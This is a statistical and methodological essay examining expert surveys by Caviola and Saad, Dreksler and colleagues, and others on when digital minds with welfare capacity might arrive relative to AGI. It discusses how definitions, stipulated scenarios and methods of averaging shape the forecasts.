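With the short timeline, digital minds come first only in the 8% of futures with the fastest progress, where the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 give them a head start. With the FAOL-like timeline, they come first in every future. Real dependence is weaker than this, so the true figures probably lie between the columns. But the definition of AGI matters more as dependence increases. The gap between the short and FAOL-like rows is 28 points under independence and at least 57 with the dial.

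A different, one-way dependence arises if AGI would make digital minds much easier to create. More of the digital-minds forecast then falls after AGI, which lowers the chance that digital minds come first. A late AGI date limits this effect. In the FAOL-like row, AGI has a 12% chance of existing by 2040 and digital minds have a 40% chance, so at least 28 of those 40 percentage points must come from digital minds created without AGI's help. A respondent who believes that digital minds need AGI has to expect AGI fairly soon or give much lower forecasts for digital minds.

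### Researchers who think AGI already exists

The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, and 22.3% of them said that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it impossible.

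The 22.3% amounts to 23 participants. Even if the participants were a random sample of AI researchers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 31%. To qualify, they only needed to have published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning, including preprints without peer review. AI Impacts has a stricter requirement, which is publication at one of a set of leading venues.

Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. Only 20 participants (19.4%) said that current methods are sufficient for AGI, so at least three of the 23 who think AGI exists did not say this. The survey defined superintelligence as a system considerably better than the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields, and 5.9% of participants said that it exists. A few participants may have read the definitions loosely or answered in a hurry.

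Most of the 23 could still be applying the definition correctly. It requires breadth and a well-trained person's level in intellectual work, and someone impressed by the systems of 2026 could reasonably think they qualify. The same person could deny that any system meets Caviola and Saad's definition, which requires matching humans at almost all economically valuable tasks, many of them physical. The 22.3% therefore doesn't carry over to that definition.

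Someone who thinks AGI has already arrived has to judge whether a digital mind existed before it, rather than forecast which will come first. Anyone who doubts that one did will answer close to 0%, whatever they expect of the next fifty years. Suppose that 22.3% of a new group of respondents gave 4.5%, the probability that Caviola and Saad's median respondent gave for digital minds existing by 2025, and that the rest averaged 30.7%, as in the original survey. The group's mean would be about 25%, nearly six points lower, even though nobody's views on digital minds had changed.

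## How much does it depend on what counts as a digital mind?

Widening the definition of a digital mind can raise the chance that digital minds come before AGI but can't lower it, because the first member of a large class can't arrive later than the first member of a smaller class inside it. Caviola and Saad's definition includes brain simulations, which widens it but hardly affects which comes first. The definition also requires a capacity for welfare roughly equal to a human's, and this restriction could matter a great deal. How much it matters depends partly on what makes a life go well, and partly on whether a data centre full of chatbots is one system or a million.

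### The three stipulations

Caviola and Saad gave respondents three stipulations before asking for any forecasts. In the first, they defined a digital mind and asked respondents not to substitute a more loaded notion of experience, under which it would be controversial whether anything has experience.

The second was the welfare floor, which required a digital mind to have a roughly human capacity for welfare. Caviola and Saad explain that people's beliefs differ widely about large populations of artificial minds that each have a little welfare capacity, and that they wanted to avoid these complications.

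Finally, only digital minds created by Earth-originating civilization counted, which excluded any made by aliens or by whoever might be simulating our universe. A survey about digital minds is likely to remind philosophers of the argument that we live in a simulation. If we do, we are digital minds ourselves, and we exist before our own AGI. Without the stipulation, someone who gives the simulation hypothesis a 10% chance could hardly have given less than a 10% chance that digital minds come first, whatever they thought about AI.

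The comprehension check tested only part of this. None of its four systems felt something but had a low welfare capacity, so a respondent who overlooked the welfare floor would still have passed. Comments show that some respondents took the floor into account, but nobody can tell how many did.

### A wider class can only arrive earlier

Take a narrow class of systems and a wide class that contains all of them and some others. For a person with consistent beliefs and one definition of AGI:

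P(wide class before AGI) = P(narrow class before AGI) + P(before AGI, only the added systems arrive)

The last term can't be negative, so widening the class never lowers the total. It raises the total only if there is some chance that one of the added systems arrives before AGI and no system from the narrow class does.

Survey respondents gave a mean chance of 18% that the first digital mind will be a brain simulation, so excluding brain simulations could lower the mean answer to the ordering question by at most 18 points, from 30.7% to 12.7%. The full drop would require every one of those simulations to precede AGI, which respondents did not expect. If the chance of such a simulation arriving before AGI is close to the 1% that Metaculus forecasters gave to mind uploading before AGI, excluding brain simulations would lower the answer by about one point.

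No such limit exists for the welfare floor, because the survey had no forecast for systems below it. Suppose someone answers the ordering question with 27.5% and thinks there is a further 20% chance that only systems below the floor will arrive before AGI. Without the floor, this person should answer 47.5%. The 20% is hypothetical, but the published answers don't rule it out.

One respondent expected many "proto" digital minds, with experience but a smaller welfare range than humans, to exist before any system that qualifies as a digital mind. The respondent thought these would probably outnumber people so quickly that their combined welfare capacity would be comparable to humanity's within a year or two. Someone with this view could give digital minds a low chance of preceding AGI and still expect a great deal of machine suffering before AGI arrives. The 27.5% is therefore at best a rough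 lower limit on the chance that computers will suffer before AGI.

The definition also excludes systems that have no experiences but might still have interests, such as desires that people can frustrate. Most respondents doubted that a computer could have welfare without experience, though Caviola and Saad suspect that respondents underappreciated the arguments that it could. If those arguments are right, people can wrong an even wider range of computers, and the first of these may come earlier.

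### Why the floor may be hard to reach

Welfare capacity depends on what can make a life go better or worse, and philosophers disagree about that. According to hedonism, only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter. A computer that did nothing except feel agony could reach the floor if the agony were intense enough, even if it were useless for any job. One respondent noted that a digital mind could have many more experiences than a human in the same time, which might also help it reach the floor.

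A digital mind would need more abilities on objective-list theories, which count love and friendship as good in themselves. To have a roughly human capacity for friendship, a system would have to remember people, understand them and care about them over long periods. A system that can do this probably has many of the abilities an AGI needs, so it may arrive no earlier than AGI. Another comment was that a system's welfare capacity might depend on how integrated it is into society, and that integration would take still more time.

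A faithful simulation of a human brain would have enough capacity for welfare to count as a digital mind on almost any theory, provided it can feel. One respondent thought the order in which digital minds and AGI arrive might depend on whether earlier systems also have enough. If they don't, there will be no digital minds until brain emulation is possible, and AGI will very probably come first.

Even under hedonism, the floor on welfare capacity in effect adds pleasure or pain to a definition that otherwise requires only some kind of subjective experience. A system that sees colours but neither enjoys nor dislikes anything has subjective experience, but on a hedonist view it has no capacity for welfare, so it doesn't count as a digital mind.

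The minimum welfare capacity required is also unclear. One comment was that human welfare capacity depends on the limits of happiness and suffering, and people may not know clearly where those limits are. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether to use those limits or the intensity of ordinary experiences, which would set a different standard.

### One mind or many

The floor on welfare capacity applies to each digital mind separately, so the answer depends on what counts as one. Suppose, for illustration, that each conversation with a chatbot involves a thousandth of a human's welfare capacity and that a data centre runs a million conversations at once. No conversation comes near the floor if each is a separate mind, but if the whole data centre is a single mind, it has the capacity of a thousand humans, and digital minds would have arrived before AGI.

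At least two respondents noticed the problem. One found it plausible that leading language models have small amounts of experience, scattered over a huge number of brief "person"-moments, and that the total might already be enough. This respondent guessed that Caviola and Saad would not count that way, and answered for more easily recognisable digital minds. Someone with the same beliefs who added up the moments could have answered 100%. Someone commenting elsewhere in the survey went further and imagined all of Claude's data centres together having one experience, possibly a very important one.

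Caviola and Saad considered setting a rule for counting minds but found no suitable one. They also judged that most answers would not depend much on the rule, and that respondents could use the comments to say if theirs did. This is reasonable for questions about the total welfare capacity of all digital minds, since the total stays much the same however the minds are counted. It is less reasonable for the question of whether digital minds or AGI will come first, which is about when a single system first passes a threshold.

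The problem would mostly disappear if the definition set no minimum amount of experience. Either a million tiny minds or one large mind would then mean that digital minds exist.

### Consciousness, sentience and agency

Surveys could also ask about conscious, sentient or agentic AI, and people understand these words differently. Dreksler and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of the words "consciousness", "sentience" and "agency" and asked which of eight mental capacities it requires. All respondents then said when an AI system would more likely than not have each capacity. They did not forecast when AI would be conscious, sentient or agentic, but the two sets of answers together give some idea of what a survey asking for those forecasts would find. The table shows the percentages for AI researchers.

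| Capacity | Consciousness requires it | Sentience requires it | Agency requires it | AI will have it by 2034 | AI will never have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and awareness | 65% | 73% | 76% | 84% | 2% |
| Intelligence | 52% | 46% | 66% | 88% | 1% |
| Motivation and action | 50% | 54% | 71% | 70% | 6% |
| Subjective experience | 53% | 55% | 27% | 59% | 12% |
| Self-awareness | 79% | 69% | 54% | 45% | 14% |
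| Pleasure or pain | 32% | 40% | 25% | 42% | 21% |
| Free will | 49% | 46% | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| Emotions | 36% | 47% | 23% | 35% | 26% |

Philosophers commonly define consciousness as the capacity for subjective experience, yet only about half of the researchers thought that consciousness requires it. Far more thought it requires self-awareness, which fewer of them expected AI to have by 2034 than subjective experience. If a survey asked when AI will be conscious without defining the word, many respondents would forecast self-awareness, and the dates would probably be later than for subjective experience.

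Defining a digital mind by agency should have the opposite effect. Researchers associated agency mainly with perception, motivation and intelligence, and at least 70% expected AI to have each of these by 2034. This is only a guess about how they would answer, because someone who thinks agency requires several capacities would expect it only once AI has all of them, and the percentages don't show which capacities each person combined.

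The word "sentience" is also a poor way to ask about suffering. Dreksler and colleagues use it to mean experience that feels good or bad, but only 40% of researchers thought sentience requires a capacity for pleasure or pain. Among the public, 59% thought so, though even more thought it requires self-awareness.

### Pleasure and pain

Respondents were more sceptical about pleasure and pain than about subjective experience in general. The share of researchers who expected AI to be capable of pleasure or pain by 2034 was 17 percentage points lower than the share who expected it to be capable of subjective experience. The gap was even larger among the public. About 24% said that AI will never have subjective experience, 47% that it will never feel pleasure or pain, and 52% that it will never have emotions.

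Anything that feels pleasure or pain has subjective experience, so a consistent person must be at least as sceptical about machines feeling pleasure or pain as about machines having subjective experience. These gaps therefore don't prove a framing effect, and may only reflect that many people can imagine a machine that sees but doesn't suffer.

Near the end, the survey asked 254 of the researchers about "suffering sentient AI systems", which Dreksler and colleagues defined as advanced AI systems able to experience pain and suffering. The median estimate of the chance that such systems will exist in 2100 was 40%, compared with 70% for AI systems with subjective experience. The means were 41% and 61%. Systems that can suffer are again a narrower class, and the order of the questions and the number of people answering also differed.

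Wording may also matter beyond the difference in class. Only 21% of these researchers said that AI will never have pleasure or pain, but later in the survey, 33% said no when asked whether suffering AI could ever become a reality. Saying that something can't happen is a stronger claim than saying that it won't, so the second figure should be the lower one. It seems unlikely that many researchers had in mind an AI that feels pleasure but not pain, which could also explain the gap. The later questions introduced suffering AI as a risk to manage, and this, or the word "suffering" itself, may have made researchers less willing to accept the idea.

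Another comparison probably isn't evidence for a framing effect, because the difference could come from the dates offered. In the questions about the eight capacities, the definition of subjective experience didn't mention pleasure or pain, and 59% of researchers thought that AI would more likely than not have it by 2034. The survey then gave a fuller definition that included pleasure and pain as examples, and at least half of the researchers who next gave a probability for 2034 answered 25% or less. But the earlier question offered no date between 2034 and 2100. Someone who thought the probability would reach 50% in 2050, the median year among researchers who could name any year, might have chosen 2034 as the nearest option.

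Dreksler and colleagues conclude that forecasts may be sensitive to which aspects of experience a definition draws attention to. They add that the capacities that seem to increase scepticism are those respondents thought contribute most to deserving moral consideration. This complicates Caviola and Saad's survey, which covers digital minds because of their moral importance. It listed pleasure and pain first among its examples of experience, and its welfare floor made them even more prominent. If that increased respondents' scepticism, a question about experience alone would have produced earlier forecasts for digital minds and a higher chance that they precede AGI.

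### Jobs that may require experience

Beliefs about whether work requires subjective experience can also limit which orders of arrival people consider possible. Dreksler and colleagues asked whether an AI system would need subjective experience to do various tasks at least as well as a skilled human. About 280 researchers and 420 members of the public answered for each task. The table gives the percentages who said yes.

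| Task | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Work as a therapist | 43% | 68% |
| Write a book that captures the complexity of the human condition | 34% | 56% |
| Pass fair sentences as a judge | 33% | 61% |
| Make a film that deeply moves the respondent | 30% | 51% |
| Compose music that evokes complex emotions in the respondent | 27% | 46% |
| Develop an important new scientific theory | 25% | 31% |
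| Work as a teacher | 23% | 38% |
| Make a blockbuster film | 19% | 27% |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 16% | 26% |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 13% | 24% |
| Accumulate vast wealth | 10% | 20% |

Suppose a researcher believes that therapy requires subjective experience and that an AGI must be able to do a therapist's job. Then AGI can't arrive before the first AI system with experience, because the first AGI would have experience. For any given year, the researcher must therefore think an AI system with experience is at least as likely to exist by then as AGI. If they give AGI an 85% chance of existing by 2040, they can't consistently give an AI system with experience only 40%.

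They still don't have to expect digital minds first, because the two could arrive together, and a tie doesn't count as "before AGI". They can also avoid the restriction, since an AGI that can do "almost all" tasks could still be a bad therapist. And the experience that therapy requires might fall short of a human's capacity for welfare, in which case the AGI would feel something without being a digital mind in Caviola and Saad's sense.

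The list contains three pairs of similar products, described once by their commercial success and once by their emotional effect. In every pair, more people said that the task requires experience when they saw the emotional description. Among researchers, 16% said so for a best-selling novel and 34% for a book that makes readers empathise deeply with its characters, compared with 26% and 56% of the public. The descriptions set different standards, because a novel can sell well without moving anyone very much. But AGI is usually defined by economic value, which is closer to the commercial descriptions. If a definition required machines to console, move and judge people as well as humans do, more respondents would probably say that any AGI must feel something.

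About a fifth of researchers and nearly a third of the public said that an AI system needs subjective experience to chat online without the other person realising it is an AI. Anyone who still believes this and thinks current chatbots can do it should conclude that AI systems with subjective experience already exist. Many would probably give up the belief instead, and that kind of change worries people who think standards for consciousness keep moving.

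### A definition based on observable traits

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, leaves open whether digital minds experience anything. He defines them by five traits that an observer can look for:

- goals or desires that stay consistent over time
- a stable and distinctive personality
- the ability to act in a complex physical or digital environment
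- the ability to learn and develop
- general intelligence or mental flexibility.

A system needs several of these traits, but not all of them, to count as a digital mind. To compare systems, Shiller scores each trait from 1 to 3, adds the scores and squares the sum. He squares it because he thinks the traits matter more in combination. A system with all five traits to a high degree gets 15², or 225. A system with a total of 10 counts as about twice as "minded" as one with a total of 7, since 100 is about twice 49.

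On this definition, digital minds would probably come before AGI. To use invented scores, an AI companion might get 3 each for a memorable personality and its ability to learn, 2 each for stable goals and intelligence, and 1 for its ability to act in the world, for a total of 11. An AGI might get 3 each for intelligence, action and learning, 2 for its goals and 1 for a bland personality, for a total of 12. Shiller sets no exact cutoff, but the companion would score nearly as high as the AGI and seems much easier to build than a machine that can do almost any job. AGI is also unlikely to arrive before any digital mind does, because an AGI would almost certainly qualify as one.

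The rule about wider classes doesn't apply to this comparison, because neither definition contains the other. Only Shiller's includes a companion that acts cheerful but feels nothing, and only Caviola and Saad's could include a system that does nothing except suffer intensely.

Shiller chose visible traits because it is easier to tell which systems appear to deserve moral consideration than which actually do. Appearances also affect how society will react, so his definition is useful for predicting public controversy. He counts the roles that users see, which avoids the problem of dividing a data centre into separate minds. If one model on one cluster of chips plays a hundred virtual friends, he counts a hundred digital minds.

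He estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s, whereas Caviola and Saad's median respondent gave only a 20% chance that even one would exist by 2030. Both could be right if there are soon hundreds of millions of AI systems with personalities and goals but none of them feel anything.

### Similar forecasts from different definitions

The opposite mistake is to treat similar numbers as confirming each other. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, the median researcher gave a 25% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034. Linear interpolation between Caviola and Saad's medians for 2030 and 2040 gives a 28% chance of digital minds by the same year. For 2100, the medians were 70% and 65%, respectively. Caviola has cited the two surveys' similar timelines as some evidence that his and Saad's sample was not badly biased.

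But the surveys asked about different systems. Dreksler and colleagues set no welfare floor, which made their milestone easier to reach. They also excluded brain simulations by asking only about AI systems, which made it harder to reach, though this can't matter much for 2034. In the near term, then, Caviola and Saad's respondents gave about the same probability to a more demanding milestone. If a welfare floor would have lowered the researchers' 25% to, say, 15%, the two groups disagreed by a factor of nearly two about the same milestone, even though their reported probabilities were similar.

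The similarity would support Caviola's argument if the floor made hardly any difference, either because respondents ignored it or because they expected the first AI systems with experience to have a human's capacity for welfare anyway. Nobody has tested this. Some of the agreement may also come from respondents choosing round numbers. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, the researchers and the public both gave 2050 as the median year for a 50% chance, although the public was considerably more likely to think it will never happen.

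Surveys of philosophers and consciousness researchers are even harder to compare, because their respondents differ and their questions are about theories or possibilities. Caviola and Saad cite the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which 36% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, more than chose any other view. The 36% is the share who prefer one theory, and some who prefer another may also think that computers could be conscious. Comparing it with the median 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle therefore doesn't show that philosophers are much more sceptical.

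Dreksler and colleagues also cite PhilPapers and a 2022 survey by Francken and others as broadly consistent with their own finding that people think AI experience is unlikely now but possible in the future. This agreement is weak, because people who share that view could still give dates decades apart. It also has no bearing on whether digital minds or AGI will come first, since a philosopher who is certain that computers can be conscious may still expect AGI to arrive long before any computer is conscious.

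## What happens when experts are told to assume a scenario?

For most of their questions about what happens after digital minds arrive, Caviola and Saad told respondents to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created in or before 2040. An assumption like this gives everyone the same starting point. It can also change their forecasts, because a world with digital minds by 2040 is probably one in which digital minds are easy to make.

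### How likely the scenario was

Many respondents probably found the scenario implausible. Their median estimate for the chance of any digital mind by 2040 was 40%, and the scenario also requires the first one to be a machine-learning system.

Respondents never gave a probability for the scenario, but their mean answers to other questions imply one between about 10% and 40%. It can't be higher than 39.8%, the mean chance they gave of digital minds existing by 2040. They also gave a mean chance of 30.2% that the first digital mind will be a brain simulation or some other system that doesn't use machine learning. Even if all of those systems arrived by 2040, the scenario would still have a 9.6% chance. Its mean probability was probably near the top of the range, since respondents expected brain simulations to take a long time.

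### The growth answers

Under this scenario, respondents estimated how many years it would take, after the first digital mind, for all digital minds existing at one time to match the combined welfare capacity of a given number of humans.

| Number of humans matched | Median | Mean, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89.2 years |
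| 1 trillion | 10 years | 497.6 years |

Someone who held all the median views would expect combined capacity to multiply by a thousand in the second year, by ten in each of the next three years, and by about four each year after that.

The means are much larger than the medians because a few respondents expected growth to take hundreds or even thousands of years. The means would be larger still if they included the "never" answers, which Caviola and Saad counted as 10,000 years in the medians but left out of the means. Among 50 answers, one "never" coded as 10,000 years would add about 200 years to the mean.

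Many of the arguments for fast growth were about computing power. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that could train the first digital mind could soon run thousands or millions of copies. One respondent calculated that if a digital mind needs about as much computation as a human brain, or 10¹⁵ operations a second, a trillion digital minds need 10²⁷ operations a second. The respondent thought this much might be available when the first digital mind appears, after allowing for more efficient software. They cited estimates that the computing power used to train AI systems grows 4.6-fold a year and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Together these give nearly 14-fold growth a year, though the world's total supply of chips need not grow as fast as the computing power used for training.

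Respondents who expected slower growth mentioned weak demand for digital minds, government bans, and energy shortages from around 2030. People might also slow down once they realise what they are creating.

Some respondents struggled to reduce the possible futures to a median. In one set of scenarios, people create a million digital minds within five years without much thought. Reaching a billion might then take hundreds of years if people realise what they have done and stop, or only a couple more years if the digital minds have a drive to reproduce. A catastrophe might also destroy the digital minds and the infrastructure they need. A single number of years can't show that a respondent has all three futures in mind.

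The scenario also left respondents to fill in many details. Some assumed that nobody bans digital minds, some very good governance, and some that digital minds grow out of large language models. Caviola and Saad note that answers may differ partly because respondents imagined different situations. The date was open too, since "in or before 2040" covers both 2027 and 2040. A respondent who imagined 2040 could assume far more computing power than one who imagined 2027, and so expect faster growth, even if they agreed about everything else.

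### Who skipped these questions

Fewer people answered many of the questions that used the scenario. Of the 67 respondents, 66 had said whether digital minds will ever be created, but 57 estimated how many digital minds would have a social function, 52 said whether digital minds' welfare would be positive or negative overall, and 47 estimated how much of that welfare would occur before deployment.

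The response counts for other questions don't fit very well with the idea that people skipped these because they rejected the scenario. Only 50 people answered a question that didn't use the scenario, about whether a computer could have welfare without subjective experience. Several wrote that they had barely thought about the subject. Two other questions without the scenario, about a moratorium and about AI safety, got 65 and 66 answers. People may have skipped questions because they were difficult, because all the forecasts were optional, or because the survey was long.

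How to interpret the growth medians depends on why people skipped the scenario questions. If those who thought digital minds by 2040 very unlikely tended to skip them, the results would mostly reflect the views of people who found the scenario plausible. If people skipped them for unrelated reasons, the missing answers would make the results less precise but wouldn't bias them. Comparing the 2040 forecasts of those who answered and those who didn't would help show which explanation is closer to the truth.

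### What the assumption tells respondents

One respondent explained that assuming the first digital mind exists by 2040 had raised their growth estimates. In that scenario, they reasoned, digital minds are presumably easy to create or a side effect of progress in AI, and whatever produced the first one will soon produce many more. Caviola and Saad call this effect "stipulative boosting".

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Of 100 possible futures, digital minds are easy to make in 50 and hard to make in the other 50. Machine-learning systems become digital minds by 2040 in 35 of the easy futures and 5 of the hard ones. Assuming that this happens leaves only those 40 futures, and 35 of them (88%) are easy ones.

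Now suppose that in 80% of easy futures and 20% of hard ones, digital minds match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind. This happens in 29 of the 40 futures that fit the scenario (28 easy and 1 hard), or about 73%. Someone who accepted the scenario but still thought easy and hard futures equally likely would answer 50%. The 23-point difference arises entirely because easy futures are more likely than hard ones to fit the scenario.

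A respondent reasoned the same way when answering a question about welfare in 2040. The respondent thought digital minds probably wouldn't exist by then, but that if they did, they would make up a high proportion of computer systems. The scenario mentions only a first digital mind, and the respondent inferred the high proportion from the kind of world that would have produced one.

Other stipulations lowered people's estimates. The respondent who expected many "proto" digital minds to come first said the welfare floor affected their growth answers, because those systems' welfare capacity didn't count towards the totals. Another comment on the dated forecasts was that the floor made digital minds less likely to reach a given collective capacity by a given year. But the floor could also shorten the time between the first digital mind and a given collective capacity. If companies already run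 millions of systems just below the floor, one upgrade could lift them all above it at about the same time.

The 2040 scenario also affects which comes first, digital minds or AGI. If you learn that a runner finished early, you should think it more likely that she won. Take the earlier illustration that combined the median forecasts for digital minds with a short AGI timeline. With independent arrival dates, digital minds had a 28% chance of coming first, and about 25 of those 28 points fell in 2040 or earlier. Digital minds have a 40% chance of existing by 2040, so if they do exist by then, the chance that they came first is 25/40, or about 63%. When a single dial controlled both technologies, the same step raises the chance from 8% to 20%. (Both calculations treat any digital mind that exists by 2040 as a machine-learning system.)

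So the growth answers apply to futures in which digital minds are considerably more likely than usual to precede AGI. This weakens the inference that digital minds will multiply quickly after AGI, because respondents made no growth forecasts for futures in which digital minds first arrive after 2040. Growth might be even faster then because more computing power would be available, or slower if digital minds arrived late because they are hard to make.

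### Learning that something happened and making it happen

You can treat an assumption as evidence about other things, or you can imagine it being true for a reason that gives you no such evidence. If you hear that a restaurant is full on a Tuesday night, you will probably conclude that the food is good. But if you imagine that the owner is paying people to sit there, you have no reason to think better of the food.

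In the example of 100 futures, 73% is the right answer for someone who learns that a digital mind exists by 2040. For the other reading, we can imagine that a government spends whatever it takes to create one by 2040 and succeeds in all 100 futures. It succeeds whether digital minds are easy or hard to make, so half of the futures are still hard ones and the answer is 50%. This assumes that the project doesn't make later digital minds easier to create, though it probably would.

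Caviola and Saad told respondents to answer as if the scenario were true, which fits learning that it is true better than making it true. But people can easily imagine a one-off event instead. Some respondents considered a future in which digital minds are research-lab curiosities, and compared them to Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Clones never became a large part of the sheep population. But anyone who learns that a machine-learning system has become a digital mind should also consider that it may have come from ordinary AI development, which produces systems in enormous numbers.

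Respondents to the moratorium question had to imagine bringing about a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040. They judged whether it would be good or bad compared with no moratorium, setting aside whether it was feasible or enforceable. The median answer was 5 on a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), and only 8 of the 65 people who answered thought it would be bad. If you learned that the whole world had kept to a moratorium for 15 years, you would also learn that governments are unusually good at cooperating, and you would expect digital minds to fare better for that reason too. The moratorium would not have caused that cooperation, so respondents should have ignored this extra reason for optimism, but nobody knows how many did.

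### Averaging conditional forecasts

Even when everyone interprets a scenario the same way, it isn't obvious how to combine their answers. In this invented example, Maya and Tom each estimate how likely a scenario is and how likely an outcome is if that scenario happens. The last column shows the product of the two estimates.

| | Scenario happens | Outcome, if the scenario happens | Both happen |
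|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Tom | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Average | 45% | 60% | 37.5% |

Their conditional answers average 60%. But they give the scenario an average probability of 45% and both events happening an average of 37.5%, which implies a conditional probability of 37.5/45, or 83%.

The calculations differ in how much weight they give Tom. In the plain average, he counts as much as Maya. In the 83% figure, each person counts in proportion to the probability they gave the scenario:

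(0.80 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.30) / (0.80 + 0.10) = 0.83

Maya's weight is therefore eight times Tom's, because if the scenario happens, it will surprise her much less than him. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand should then trust Maya more, at least if understanding why the scenario happened also helps to predict what comes next.

The 83% figure is the right one if you want a single group forecast that changes as a consistent person's would on learning that the scenario has happened. The 60% figure is right if you want the experts' average view of the consequences, with each expert counting equally. It's also the better forecast when the scenario's arrival wouldn't show who was better informed. For example, Maya might predict AI progress well but have no special insight into how voters will react. Or a government might bring the scenario about by decree, for reasons neither expert was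 trying to predict.

The growth medians, like the plain average, count everyone equally. Weighting answers by each person's 2040 forecast could change the results, because the median chance of digital minds by 2040 was 50.5% among digital minds researchers and only 15% among professional forecasters. A researcher who gave the first figure would count more than three times as much as a forecaster who gave the second, and a person who gave 0% would not count at all. Excluding that person makes sense, since someone who is certain that computers can't feel anything has no settled view about how fast digital minds would multiply and has to invent one for the survey.

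Caviola and Saad didn't publish weighted growth estimates. Weighting would make the growth forecasts even faster if people who expect digital minds early also expect them to multiply quickly, but the published results don't show whether they do.

### A larger survey about the economy

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) reports a much larger survey that also used scenarios. This working paper, from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, is about the US economy, not digital minds. It is useful here because each respondent said how likely every scenario was, what would happen in it, and what they expected overall.

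The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, which is a major weakness, but those who did took it seriously. It required eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour.

Respondents read three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs that take up to five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can shorten years of research to months or days. The scenarios cover only what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, not how widely people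 use it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%.

The table compares median forecasts for 2050 with and without the assumption of rapid progress. "AI experts" combines people from companies and policy organisations. The growth figures are annual averages for 2045 to 2049.

| | Economists, overall | Economists, rapid scenario | AI experts, overall | AI experts, rapid scenario |
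|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in gross domestic product (GDP) | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 58.3% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 75% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

These changes are substantial, but modest for a world in which machines surpass people at most tasks. Economists' forecasts under rapid progress all have rough parallels in US history, such as economic growth after the Second World War. In their written explanations, economists emphasised how long new technologies take to spread through an economy. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may also have relied too heavily on the past figures shown next to the questions. Caviola and Saad's respondents had no history of digital minds to look at, which may be one reason their growth forecasts are so much more dramatic.

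Economists were also less certain when told to assume rapid progress. For growth from 2025 to 2029, the standard deviation of their pooled forecast rose by a third, from 1.49 to 1.98 percentage points.

Learning that AI progressed rapidly is different from making it progress rapidly, and that difference matters in this survey too. Economists expected 59.2% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 if AI progress was slow, and 55.0% if it was rapid. With about 270 million adults, the gap is roughly 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs attributable to AI. They acknowledge in a footnote that worlds with rapid progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure AI's effect. For instance, rapid progress by 2030 would suggest that no war had cut off the supply of advanced chips. The absence of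 such a war would itself help employment, so the gap could understate the number of jobs that AI eliminates. Other differences could make the gap too large.

Karger and colleagues use both ways of combining conditional forecasts. Their headline medians don't account for how likely each person thought the scenario was, as in the 60% calculation. To study disagreement, they also fit a probability distribution to each person's forecasts and pool the distributions. In the pooled forecast for rapid progress, each person's weight depends on the probability they gave that scenario, as in the 83% calculation. For economic growth up to 2029, the two methods give almost the same middle value, 3.3% and 3.4%. They differ more at the high end, where growth has a 10% chance of exceeding 5.5% in the headline figures and 6.4% in the pooled forecast. Weighting may explain some of that difference, but pooling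 would widen the range even without weighting, because it includes disagreement between people.

In the economists' pooled forecasts of growth up to 2029, about 16% of the total variance came from disagreement about what would happen within a scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would happen. Most of the rest was each person's own uncertainty. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of powerful AI and much less about whether it will arrive.

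That comparison somewhat understates the role of disagreement about AI progress, because it combines the slow and moderate scenarios into one. An economist who is sure of slow progress and one who is sure of moderate progress count as agreeing. But economists' growth forecasts for those two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart. A rough calculation suggests that separating the scenarios would attribute about 2% more of the variance to disagreement about AI progress, so the conclusion probably still holds. Nobody can do the same analysis for the growth of digital minds, since respondents made those forecasts only under the 2040 scenario.

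### How consistent people's answers are

Psychological experiments suggest that people often reason badly about conditional probabilities. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1980), in *Causal Schemas in Judgments under Uncertainty*, asked 165 people whether it is more likely that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. If blue eyes are equally common in both generations, the probabilities are equal. Only 75 said so. Another 69 thought the daughter of a blue-eyed mother was more likely to have blue eyes, and 21 thought the mother of a blue-eyed daughter was.

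People seem to give more weight to evidence when it is a cause of what they are predicting than when it is an effect. To use the 2040 scenario properly, respondents had to reason from an effect, the arrival of a digital mind, back to the conditions that produced it. The respondent who described stipulative boosting did this, but others may have done it too little.

Presenting a problem with counts instead of percentages can help people reason correctly. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave students problems such as working out how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. The students reasoned correctly about 16% of the time when the problems used percentages, and 46% of the time when they used counts of people. Imagining 100 futures, as above, also replaces percentages with counts. Neither experiment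 involved experts or forecasts about AI, so the results show that such errors are common, but not how large they were in the AI surveys.

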